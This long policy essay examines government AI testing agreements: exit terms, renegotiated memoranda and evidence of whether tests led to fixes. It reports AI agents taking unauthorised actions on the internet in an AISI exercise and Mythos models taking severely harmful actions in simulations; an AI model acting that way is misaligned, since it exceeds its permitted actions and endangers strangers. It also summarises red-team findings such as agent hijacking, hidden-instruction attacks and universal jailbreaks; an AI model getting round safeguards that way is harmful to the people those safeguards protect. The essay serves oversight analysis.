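An agreement can fall into disuse without either party announcing or explaining it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the company's memorandum with the British government stayed in place, and on paper the two were still researching security risks together. Sometimes only part of the work stops, as when CAISI kept testing models but no longer published its assessments.

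Formal endings are easier to notice. An agreement can expire on an agreed date, or one party can give notice that it is leaving. It may also end because the developer is sold to an owner that the government doesn't trust, or because the parties can't agree on terms. Scripps News reported that Anthropic would not supply its Claude model to the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered an end to the company's federal contracts, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). He and his defence secretary still outlined a six-month period for phasing out Anthropic's tools, Tom's Hardware reported.

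In most contracts, a party can also leave if the other breaks a serious promise. This remedy works badly for a public testing body. If a developer delivers its model ten days late and the tester ends the agreement, the developer escapes the test. The tester needs remedies that keep the agreement going, such as extra testing days or a public note about the late delivery. A developer whose secrets have leaked has a better reason to act at once, but instead of ending the agreement, it could suspend access until the tester repairs its security and set a date for deciding whether to resume.

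### Article 6 of the consortium template

Article 6 of NIST's consortium template covers several of these endings and lets either NIST or a member leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. That is reasonable for a group that studies how to measure AI, since the other members can continue the work when one leaves.

The same clause in a testing agreement would let a developer withdraw before a test it expected to go badly. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 October and has promised the testers access from 1 September. In July its staff find that the model is alarmingly good at hacking. If the developer gives notice on 1 August, the agreement ends on 31 August, the day before the test should start. With a 90-day notice period, it would have had to give notice by 2 June to avoid the test, before it knew about the problem. A testing agreement should therefore have a longer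 notice period than the consortium's, and the developer should still have to deliver any model due before the period ends.

NIST can end the agreement immediately after certain foreign changes of control. If a company close to a hostile government bought a member, a 30-day wait would give it plenty of time to copy what other members had shared. The CRADA statute also addresses foreign control by requiring a laboratory's director, before signing with a foreign-controlled company, to consider whether that company's home government lets Americans enter similar agreements.

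A domestic takeover can cause trouble too. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding-tool company SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, extended it, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Although this was a commercial contract and both companies had money to lose, it shows that a notice to leave can start a negotiation, which may take more than 30 days. When a developer changes hands, the new owner should confirm in writing that it will keep the developer's testing promises.

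A tester can also come under new control. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes staff at a technical unit of the Commerce Department reporting informally to a White House office, which a developer that signed with the unit may not have expected. Testing agreements should let the developer ask for a review when another part of government takes over the tester. Tests should continue during the review, because otherwise any reorganisation would give the developer an excuse to stop one.

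NIST can also end a member's agreement immediately if the member does not sign an amendment in time. This lets the agency update more than 280 agreements without negotiating each one, but members can only accept the new terms or leave. If a testing agreement contained such a clause, officials could rewrite the rules on secrecy or permitted use halfway through a test and drop any developer that objected. A fairer clause would give developers 60 days to consider an amendment and keep the old terms for tests already begun.

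### The renegotiated American memoranda

The government has explained why it changed its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but has said very little about what it changed. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, CAISI renegotiated them to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI policy.

The main promise, access to major new models before and after public release, still seems to be in place, because NIST's 2026 description of CAISI's agreements also covers both periods. The description adds testing in classified environments and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". It treats all of CAISI's agreements together, so the two older ones may not include all of these features.

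NIST's 2026 press release did not repeat its 2024 plan to work with the British institute. A short press release can omit a term that is still in force, so this is weak evidence that officials dropped the plan. But in September the White House asked the same two companies to keep new models from AISI, and a member of Congress could then reasonably ask whether the revised memoranda had made that easier.

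The Action Plan may have changed what the government can do with test results. According to Tom's Hardware, it instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing information with a research partner that had no power over them. If CAISI can now pass results to regulators, each company would want to know whether that applies to what it disclosed under the earlier terms. An amendment should normally leave old information under the old terms, unless it is evidence of illegal conduct or a serious danger.

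NIST's announcements do not give the length of either version, the rules for leaving, or the date the new terms took effect. It is also unclear whether the companies could have refused the changes and kept their original memoranda. Anthropic may have been reluctant to start another dispute because it was already in court with the government, though officials also badly wanted access to Mythos. A one-page summary of the changes would have answered most of these questions without revealing a trade secret.

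### What became of the consortium

Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. In the new text, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It is unclear how many members signed the revised agreement.

Little news followed for more than a year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown from about 200 partners to about 280, but that NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The law firm King & Spalding's *NIST establishes AI centers to advance US manufacturing productivity* does mention a consortium workshop on how AI agents use tools, and an August 2025 update on its lessons.

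On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and announced a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. Members would also promote the use of American AI technology. This fits the direction Wired had reported, so the 2025 revision looks like an early step in a longer change.

The planned work has changed less than the stated aims. Most of the six task groups that NIST listed deal with testing, risk or documentation. One will study how language models leak sensitive information and resist attack, and NIST is restarting an earlier group on chemical and biological security. A scientist who joined to work on dangerous capabilities could still find useful work, if their organisation accepted the new terms.

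NIST said in its press release that existing members "must sign an amendment", but wrote in the Federal Register only that they "may be asked" to sign. "Must" is the safer reading, since Article 6 lets the agency remove a member that misses the deadline. By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members with "active" CRADAs, which suggests that some agreements had already ended. It expected work to resume "in earnest" in August.

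Some drafts evidently needed correcting. NIST told members to request a new version if theirs contained an error, and not to sign one that named the wrong lead researcher. It also said new team members could not take part until a completed amendment named them. A deadline that can end an agreement should therefore pause while the agency corrects its own paperwork.

The agency also says it will take "appropriate action" against members whose public statements go beyond its approved wording. A university that joined in 2024 to develop safety standards therefore had to accept new aims and new limits on its speech, or lose its place. A university loses fairly little by leaving a research group, but a public testing body may have no other way to examine an unreleased model if the developer leaves.

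### Duties that should outlast the agreement

A developer that leaves an agreement will want its models and documents back. If the testers hold a copy of the model's weights, they should return or delete it within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, and certify this in writing. They also need to check backups and any copies held by contractors. A certificate cannot prove that every copy is gone, but if the agreement is binding, a false one would give the developer a strong legal claim.

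Most testers use a model through the developer's servers, so they have no copy to return. But the developer may have a record of every question they asked. If it trained its next model on those questions, that model might pass the test without being any safer. The developer should delete the testers' questions, or at least keep them out of training, and this duty should last as long as other testers use the same questions.

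Secrecy should continue after the agreement ends, but for most information it should not be permanent. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, under which a contractor runs an American physics laboratory, offers a useful model in its notice for certain data that a laboratory and a company produce together. The notice bars disclosure outside the government and its contractors, with some exceptions, until a stated number of years after the data were first produced. Because the period runs from that date, neither party can change its length by choosing when to end the agreement.

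The parties can use the same approach for a testing method they developed together. For a trade secret that the developer brought to the test, any expiry date on its label should still apply after the agreement ends.

The testers' right to publish must also survive the end of the agreement. Otherwise a developer could read a critical draft, give notice and argue that the permission to publish had ended too. The testers should publish any finding from tests completed before the last day, after the normal review for secrets and errors. If they had finished only half of their planned attempts, they could report how many they finished and make no overall judgement.

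A developer that leaves an agreement should still let the testers check its repairs to unresolved safety problems, even if those problems have been published. Without this duty, leaving would be the easiest way to close a finding. Suppose the filter in the earlier example still stops only 62 of 100 attacks when the developer leaves. The developer should tell the testers when it has repaired the filter and let them repeat that one test. If it refuses, the public notice should continue to list the finding as unresolved.

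General reporting rules may cover some of these dangers. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. If that requirement has legal force, it could still bind a developer that has left a testing agreement. But a report made after an attack can't replace an earlier warning about a weak filter.

The parties cannot promise to delete everything, because testing bodies have to keep public records. The Federal Records Act allows American agencies to destroy records only under approved schedules, and the Public Records Act 1958 requires British departments to select records for permanent preservation. The agreement should treat the model as the developer's property, on loan to the testers, and keep it separate from their reports and the shared log. An auditor who asks in 2030 why a dangerous model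 passed in 2026 will need the reports and the log, but probably not the weights.

### The British memoranda on duration and exit

Of four memoranda that the British government has published with AI companies, only Google DeepMind's has an end date.

| Memorandum | Published | Duration | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | None stated | No clause |
| Cohere | June 2025 | None stated | No clause |
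| OpenAI | July 2025 | None stated | No clause |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 36 months from the last signature | No clause |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, promises less on safety than the other developers. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) provides only that cooperation "may include exploring" research with AISI. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is similar. It has no end date or exit clause and does not commit either party to any future arrangement (Australian Government, 2026).

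These memoranda are not binding, so a company could leave any of them at any time without an exit clause, and might not have to tell the minister. A notice clause would still be worth having, because it would make the departure visible and give AISI time to ask about unfinished work.

An end date is useful for a similar reason. Google DeepMind and the government will have to decide by about December 2028 whether to renew, and someone may then ask how much "priority technical access" AISI actually received. The other three memoranda have no end date, so the parties never have to make that decision. These memoranda could stay on the government's website for years after the cooperation has stopped, and readers might assume that AISI still tests the companies' models. An annual statement of whether each memorandum is in use would prevent this.

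Expiry also has a drawback, because a developer can let an agreement lapse without seeming to withdraw. The parties could avoid this by having the agreement renew automatically each year unless one of them publicly objects.

The UK AI Security Institute has arrangements beyond these four documents. Its separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind may have its own exit terms, and so may any confidential testing agreement. Outsiders cannot check the exit terms of the American voluntary framework because, as The Information reported, the government has refused to release the text.

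### How easy should leaving be?

Parties can sign an agreement more readily if it is easy to leave. A developer's lawyers will worry less about a vague promise if the company can leave in a month, and a small testing office can start work before it has settled every detail. Strict exit terms might have kept some developers from signing.

The right to end an agreement also protects both sides from political change. Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the Biden administration and, less than two years later, were dealing with officials who had different aims. If a future government wanted to use their unprotected models for espionage and call it testing, the companies should be able to leave. The government may also need to leave, for example if a developer keeps advertising the government's tests as an official endorsement.

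A developer has the most reason to leave an agreement just before a test it expects to fail. It may not need to leave, because testers who know it can end their access next month may soften a finding or delay an awkward question, and nobody outside would notice. No developer seems to have publicly withdrawn from an agreement with CAISI or AISI. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the possibility of withdrawal has influenced a test.

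The simplest remedy is to give public notice when a developer withdraws. Within two working days, the testing body would publish the date, the developer's name, and the number of tests and serious findings still open. Customers and insurers could then ask the developer why it had left. A developer with a good reason, such as a leak at the testing body, could publish its reply at the same time.

Publicity works less well when the company has a convenient alternative. A developer leaving CAISI could claim that outsiders still check its models because it had hired an auditor under the White House Accord, though that auditor might never see a classified test. A withdrawal notice should therefore list the kinds of test that will stop.

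A duty to finish tests under way would better protect against early withdrawal. The parties would have to define "under way" carefully, because otherwise a developer could leave the day before testers get access. The duty could begin when the developer tells the testers that a covered model is coming, or when its own tests first reach an agreed danger level, whichever happens first. The developer would then have to provide the final version of the model, answer questions and allow one retest, even if the notice period ended in the meantime.

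This duty has to be in a binding contract, since a developer that is leaving has little reason to honour a memorandum. Even then, a court might not act before launch. A payment fixed in advance for each missed day would be quicker, but it would have to be very large to matter to a company with billions in revenue. A hostile developer could also supply a working model but answer every question as unhelpfully as possible. The duty would work best with a company that was tempted to skip one bad test but still wanted a decent relationship with the government.

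Only a statute can require testing from a developer that is determined to leave its agreement. The statute should cover every developer whose models reach a certain level of danger, whether or not it has an agreement. A narrower law that required only companies that withdrew to submit their next model for testing would punish them for having signed, because a company that had never joined would have no such duty.

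Until such a law exists, a sensible agreement would include 90 days' notice, a binding duty to finish tests, and a public statement upon withdrawal. Developers may object that 90 days is too long if a government misuses their models. The agreement could let them suspend access immediately in that case, as long as an independent arbitrator with security clearance reviews the evidence within five days and can order the test to resume.

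## What the tests have changed

The loss when a developer leaves a testing agreement depends on what the tests were achieving. Testing can have results at four levels: testers complete a test, they find a flaw, the developer fixes it, and the fix prevents harm. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Testers can complete ten tests and find nothing, the developer may never fix a flaw they report, and a fix may close a gap that no criminal would have used.

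### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI's best-known figure belongs to the first level. In May 2026 NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not say how many flaws the centre had found or how many of those the developers had fixed. NIST also didn't define an evaluation, so testing one model for both hacking and biology could count as one or two. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on CAISI's biological and hacking evaluations. The total also seems to include both tests before release and tests of models already on the market, so it doesn't show how often CAISI had a chance to influence a launch.

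An evaluation that finds no flaw can still be useful. Officials who learn that a model is bad at designing pathogens can spend their time on a more dangerous one. But a higher number of evaluations is not necessarily better, because an office that wanted an impressive total could run many short tests, and testers already get little time with each model.

### The fixes of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had fixed after working with CAISI and AISI. These are still the best-documented cases.

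CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent to control the computers it could reach during a session and impersonate the customer on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

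This is the clearest public example of a government test leading to a fix. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, and a less persistent team might have stopped there. Customers apparently already had the product, so they were exposed until the fix. OpenAI's account does not mention how long that was or whether CAISI repeated the attack afterward.

AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological content, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off selected protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could test separate parts of the defence.

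The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, how long the changes took, or whether some reports led to none. AISI then attacked the strengthened system again as a whole, but OpenAI doesn't say how many individual fixes held. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Anyone trying to develop a new attack would probably have set off many warnings and lost their account.

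Anthropic let both testing bodies examine several early versions of its classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers also received models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and live scores from the classifiers. They were in daily contact with the company during critical phases.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the types of flaws testers found but doesn't count them. Testers misled the classifiers with hidden instructions, disguised harmful requests, and found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its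 safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. The redesign may have helped more than the patches, because it could also stop attacks that nobody had tried yet. Anthropic continued to send the testers improved versions, but it doesn't report how long the repairs took or how many withstood a second attack.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that refers readers to the two blog posts for details, and AISI's statement does the same. Both public bodies therefore endorsed the accounts, and would presumably have objected to an invented flaw. But all four organisations had reason to welcome a success story, and none mentioned a flaw that a developer had declined to fix. Neither company reported that a finding had delayed a launch or limited who could use a product.

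### Release decisions in 2026

By 2026 the models were better at hacking, and governments were more willing to intervene in model releases. The table shows how far public evidence connects government test results to what the developers did.

| Model | Changed safeguards? | Changed access? | Changed the release date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Anthropic limited access, with no clear link to a government result | No sign of it |
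| GPT-5.5 | Yes, several updates | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Government review did, though perhaps not a test result | The same review delayed the wider launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | No, a company's finding did | CAISI's tests may have helped to restore it | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | OpenAI cited its own assessment | OpenAI cited its own assessment |

AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had similar hacking abilities. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic nonetheless kept Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT. A high score therefore doesn't determine how a company releases a model. AISI may not intend it to, since its practice networks lacked some features of real ones, such as staff defending them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

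AISI's tests led OpenAI to update GPT-5.5's safeguards several times. AISI's experts had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking the final version of the safeguards. The updates may have worked well, but AISI could not confirm this, even though the public was using the model.

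The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that government review can affect who gets access to a model and when. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and it released the model more widely in July.

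It is less clear that a test result caused the delay. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved it. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, so the officials may have relied partly on the company's own figures. The government used the extra weeks for more testing, but no public result shows that it found anything a normal launch would have missed.

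According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, and OpenAI blocked the particular attacks AISI reported. OpenAI says it reproduces and blocks a jailbreak, then retests the repair. That is a weaker check than a second attempt by AISI, whose testers know how they might vary the attack.

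### Claude Fable 5

Government testers took part in the work that ended the suspension of Claude Fable 5, though they had not found the flaw that led to it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Customers regained access on 1 July, after 19 days.

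In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is one of the few public examples of a government body testing a safeguard before and after a repair. However, CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic, which wanted to redeploy the model. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong, its tests are weak evidence that the repair was important.

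It is also hard to say how much CAISI's verdict mattered. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments. A good test result may have been necessary, but the reported conditions concern Anthropic's conduct, not the new classifier's performance.

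The two sides disagree about whether the flaw was serious. Sacks, the White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix it before the order, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. If so, the suspension protected few people, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic is not neutral, but other researchers could check its claim by running the same prompts on the models it named.

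The dispute changed the terms of later tests, at least on paper. Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work beside the testers, computing power for their research, and a chance to test new safeguards after a serious jailbreak. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the company had commercial reasons to end the dispute, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

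### GPT-6 Astra and the July accident

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in August 2026 and restricted its most advanced hacking functions. These changes were larger than any that AISI or CAISI had produced in earlier cases. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes them to the company's own tests, which put Astra at the "Critical" level of its internal risk scale, and to lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face. It does not credit any government test. In the remarks that CBS News quoted, Altman did not name any change that OpenAI had made because of the government's review.

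Earlier government findings may still have helped. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI tries jailbreaks from previous testing periods on each new model to make sure they no longer work. If that collection includes AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6, one week of work by government testers could protect every later model. OpenAI does not say whose attacks the collection includes.

AISI's most visible effect in the summer of 2026 came from an accident in its July exercise, when agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed. It paused some external hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, eWeek reported. The exercise therefore improved security but temporarily reduced outside testing. AISI was also slow to warn developers. OpenAI says AISI told it about its model's part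 only on 3 August, six days after shutting down the runs.

In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Training that Anthropic had planned regardless of AISI's accident may explain most of this improvement. According to eWeek, Anthropic was still waiting to complete its review of AISI's transcripts on 10 September, nine days after Mythos 5.1 came out.

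### What prevents a causal conclusion

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's filter stops 62 of 100 attacks before a government test and 95 after the repair. The test appears to account for all 33 additional attacks stopped, but if the developer's staff would have raised the figure to 90 by launch without help, the test accounts for only 5. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the test, and the staff may not know either.

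Some of the flaws AISI discovered would probably have come to light anyway, because companies' internal teams and private testers also search extensively. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other tests in 2025. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a private research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent after 40 hours of testing, VentureBeat reported.

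AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search, which suggests that human experts notice things the search misses. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also required knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI, a combination that OpenAI praised. But government testers had information that real attackers lack, and without it attackers might not have found some of these flaws for a long time.

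Developers also choose which models to submit, which could bias the results in either direction. Government testers will find little and look ineffective if a company submits only its best-protected models, but they will look very productive if it asks for help with its most worrying ones. Either way, the results provide little information about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't give to AISI before release.

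Secrecy further distorts the record, so published cases could exaggerate or understate the value of testing. A company can easily announce a flaw it has repaired, but has good reason to keep quiet about one it can't repair. CAISI removed a possible source of less flattering results when it stopped publishing. Secrecy can also hide successes. CAISI may, for example, have found a way for a model to damage a power grid, seen the developer fix it, and been unable to tell anyone.

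Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't help much in judging what the tests have changed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts involving hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but better training could account for the whole difference. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that attackers had designed the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, across the industry, the time needed to defeat some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though attackers still succeeded against every system.

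The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar models that no government has tested. Models from companies that refuse tests are a poor substitute, because those companies probably also differ in how much they spend on safety. Research on older partnerships in other industries can suggest what to expect, but it can't provide figures for AI models.

Harm avoided is the hardest level to measure. No testing body or developer seems to have shown publicly that a government test prevented a particular attack. A fair estimate would also have to subtract the harm that testing causes. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 kept a useful tool from people who defend computer networks, as OpenAI complained, and Fable 5's new classifier blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The July exercise put strangers at risk. These harms may be small compared with one prevented disaster, but they are much easier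 to observe.

### A study that developers could accept

CAISI, AISI and the five developers that have agreements with CAISI could answer many of these questions within a year. Suppose they agree to study 12 models. Before each test, the developer gives an independent auditor a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. The testers report what they find, the developer makes its repairs, and the testers attack the repaired version. If the tests produce 60 serious findings, the results might look like this:

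| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Findings new to the developer | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Findings fixed within 90 days | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Median time to fix, with unfixed findings included | 9 days |
| Fixes that passed a retest by the testers | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Findings that were new, fixed and passed a retest | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Models for which a result changed access or the release date | 2 of 12 (17%) |

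The fifth figure is the most informative because it leaves out flaws the developer already knew about, repairs that failed, and repairs that nobody checked. In this example, a press release could accurately list 60 findings and 48 fixes, although the tests had led to only 18 confirmed repairs of flaws that were new to the developer. Those 18 repairs could still be an excellent result if one of them stopped the model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

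The study should calculate the pass rate as a share of all fixes, including those not retested, so that nobody benefits from skipping a retest. If testers had time to retest only 40 of the 48 fixes and 30 passed, the rate would be 63% rather than 75%. The median repair time should count the 12 unfixed findings as still open. Otherwise, a developer could improve its median by never repairing the hardest flaws.

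A developer might also fill its sealed list with vague entries such as "the filter may miss disguised requests", and then claim that it had known about every flaw. The auditor should accept an entry only if it is detailed enough for someone to reproduce the flaw. The developer's staff might also have found some of the 36 new flaws later without the government's tests. To find out, the developer could have one team repair the flaws while a second team, which hasn't seen the government's reports, keeps searching the old version until launch. If the second team found 12 of the 36, at most 24 could be credited to the tests alone.

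Some findings matter far more than others, so the study would need a common scale of severity. Anthropic is already drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. OpenAI says it is working on a common rating system too. The testers should give each finding its first score, since developers have an incentive to call their own flaws minor.

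The study could also create the missing comparison group without leaving any model untested. For each model, a coin toss would decide whether government testers start with the protections against hacking or those against biological misuse. After the developer fixes the weaknesses they find, a separate team would make 100 attempts against each set of protections. The government would then test the second set before launch. If the separate team succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts against the protections the government had already tested, and in 30 of 100 against the others, the test would have stopped about 10 attacks in every 100. Over many models, the coin toss would prevent the developer or the testers from always starting with the weaker protections.

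This part would be harder to arrange because it might take three weeks with a stable version of the model, which is more than testers usually get. A repair to one filter might also strengthen the other, and the comparison would then understate the benefit. Twelve models are too few to detect a small effect. Even the simpler figures would be uncertain. With 60 findings, the 60% share of new flaws would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and probably more, because flaws in the same model tend to resemble each other.

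Developers could fairly easily accept publication of these totals, since none reveals an attack or a training method. The shared log would already contain most of the data, and Anthropic has promised to let government partners test new safeguards. The main extra costs would be the auditor, the second internal team and the retests. If the parties found the coin toss too burdensome, they could start with only the sealed lists and repair times.

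The best available substitute for measuring harm avoided is probably a search of the developer's records. After repairing a flaw, the developer could look for customers who had used it earlier and count the accounts that tried to exploit it in the next 90 days. If 14 accounts tried and failed, the repair blocked those attempts, though some may have come from security researchers rather than criminals.

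## What studies of older partnerships found

Governments shared risks and secrets with companies long before they tested AI models. They have paid consortia to build railways and hospitals, exchanged warnings of cyber attacks with private firms, and collected confidential reports from pilots. Researchers and auditors have studied these arrangements for decades, but they have more often described how the arrangements work than measured their benefits.

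### Railways and hospitals

Forrer, Kee and colleagues (2010), in *Public–Private Partnerships and the Public Accountability Question*, wanted to help public managers keep control of long partnerships, especially in infrastructure. They define a partnership as an ongoing agreement in which a company helps to decide how to provide a public service, helps to produce it and shares the risk. They used case studies, government audits and interviews to draw up a list of six things to assess before and during a partnership: risk, costs and benefits, social and political impact, expertise, collaboration, and performance measurement. They did not test whether partnerships that follow this advice do better.

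One of their examples is the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, a partnership with a consortium of defence contractors. Its programme officer developed robust performance measures only after the partnership had begun. Coast Guard leaders felt they were trying to catch up, and the contractors did not fully support the measures. An AI developer will likewise find it easier to accept a measure, such as the share of repairs that pass a retest, before it receives its first bad result.

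Forrer and colleagues' account of incentives applies less well to AI safety testing. They expect a well-designed partnership to tie both sides' fortunes to the project's success. A company that runs a toll road for 30 years loses money if the road falls apart. But an AI developer may lose money when a safety test works, because a good test can find a flaw that delays a launch. Testing agreements therefore need firmer duties than partnerships in which both sides profit from good work.

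Secrecy about a rail project in Vancouver left even the politicians who approved it short of information. *Implications of Private-Public Partnerships on the Development of Urban Public Transit Infrastructure* (Siemiatycki, 2006) uses interviews, public meetings, planning documents and press coverage to study the new line to the city's airport and the suburb of Richmond. The project office kept the two final bids confidential to protect the bidders' technology and its own bargaining position. The public knew roughly what the line would cost, but not the exact terms of either bid. Some information also did not reach the regional politicians who had to approve the financing. The office instead released reports by consultants bound by confidentiality clauses.

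Many of the firms that wrote the critical reports openly supported partnerships, and some had given large sums to the parties in power. Repeated requests for the province's auditor general to conduct a review failed. A fairness auditor certified the bidding, but the public could not learn from his certificate what was in the technical reports. Documents later released under freedom-of-information law showed that the project had sometimes kept unfavourable study results from the public.

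Siemiatycki warns against generalising from this single case. Critics had also complained about a lack of transparency on Vancouver's two earlier lines, which the government had procured traditionally, so the partnership may not have caused the secrecy. The case is still a useful warning for AI testing, because secrecy meant to keep bids from competitors also kept information from people whose job was to judge the project. A committee overseeing CAISI or AISI would be in the same position if it received only summaries that the developer and the tester had approved.

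Britain's Private Finance Initiative produced a much larger set of contracts. Companies raised the money for hospitals, schools and roads, then received public payments, often for 25 to 30 years. In 2011 the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, complained that departments and investors had hidden behind commercial confidentiality, which obscured the full costs and benefits. By 2018 more than 700 such deals were in operation, and the National Audit Office still found a lack of data on the benefits of private finance. This suggests that a government that doesn't require evidence when it signs a contract may still lack it decades later.

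The committee's argument depended heavily on the large sums that taxpayers were paying. Developers receive little or no public money under testing agreements, so that argument is much weaker for AI. The main reason to publish AI test results is that a dangerous model can hurt strangers. This is a good reason to disclose a safety score but a weak one to disclose a developer's costs or profit margins.

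A Dutch study of four partnerships is more encouraging. *Transparency in public-private partnerships* (Reynaers and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2015) distinguishes external transparency, what outsiders can see, from internal transparency, whether the government and the company themselves have the information and can interpret it. The partnerships were very transparent about inputs, but less so about processes and outputs. Some had clear standards for what they should deliver, while in others disagreement over those standards reduced transparency.

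*Public Water in Private Hands* (Reynaers) found grounds for modest optimism about a Dutch waste water plant, the biggest in Europe. Clear output specifications, performance monitoring and well-managed cooperation had helped to protect transparency and quality. *Public Values in Public-Private Partnerships* (Reynaers, 2014) similarly found that a partnership can threaten, protect or even strengthen public values, depending on the phase of the project and the aspect of the value examined.

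AI testing resembles the Dutch cases that fared less well. A laboratory can check treated water against a fixed limit, but no such limit exists for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Developers and testers can reduce this problem by agreeing before a test which results will count as serious. The idea of internal transparency is also useful, because a rule on publication achieves nothing if the testers lack the information. AISI lacked it before the launch of Mythos 5.1.

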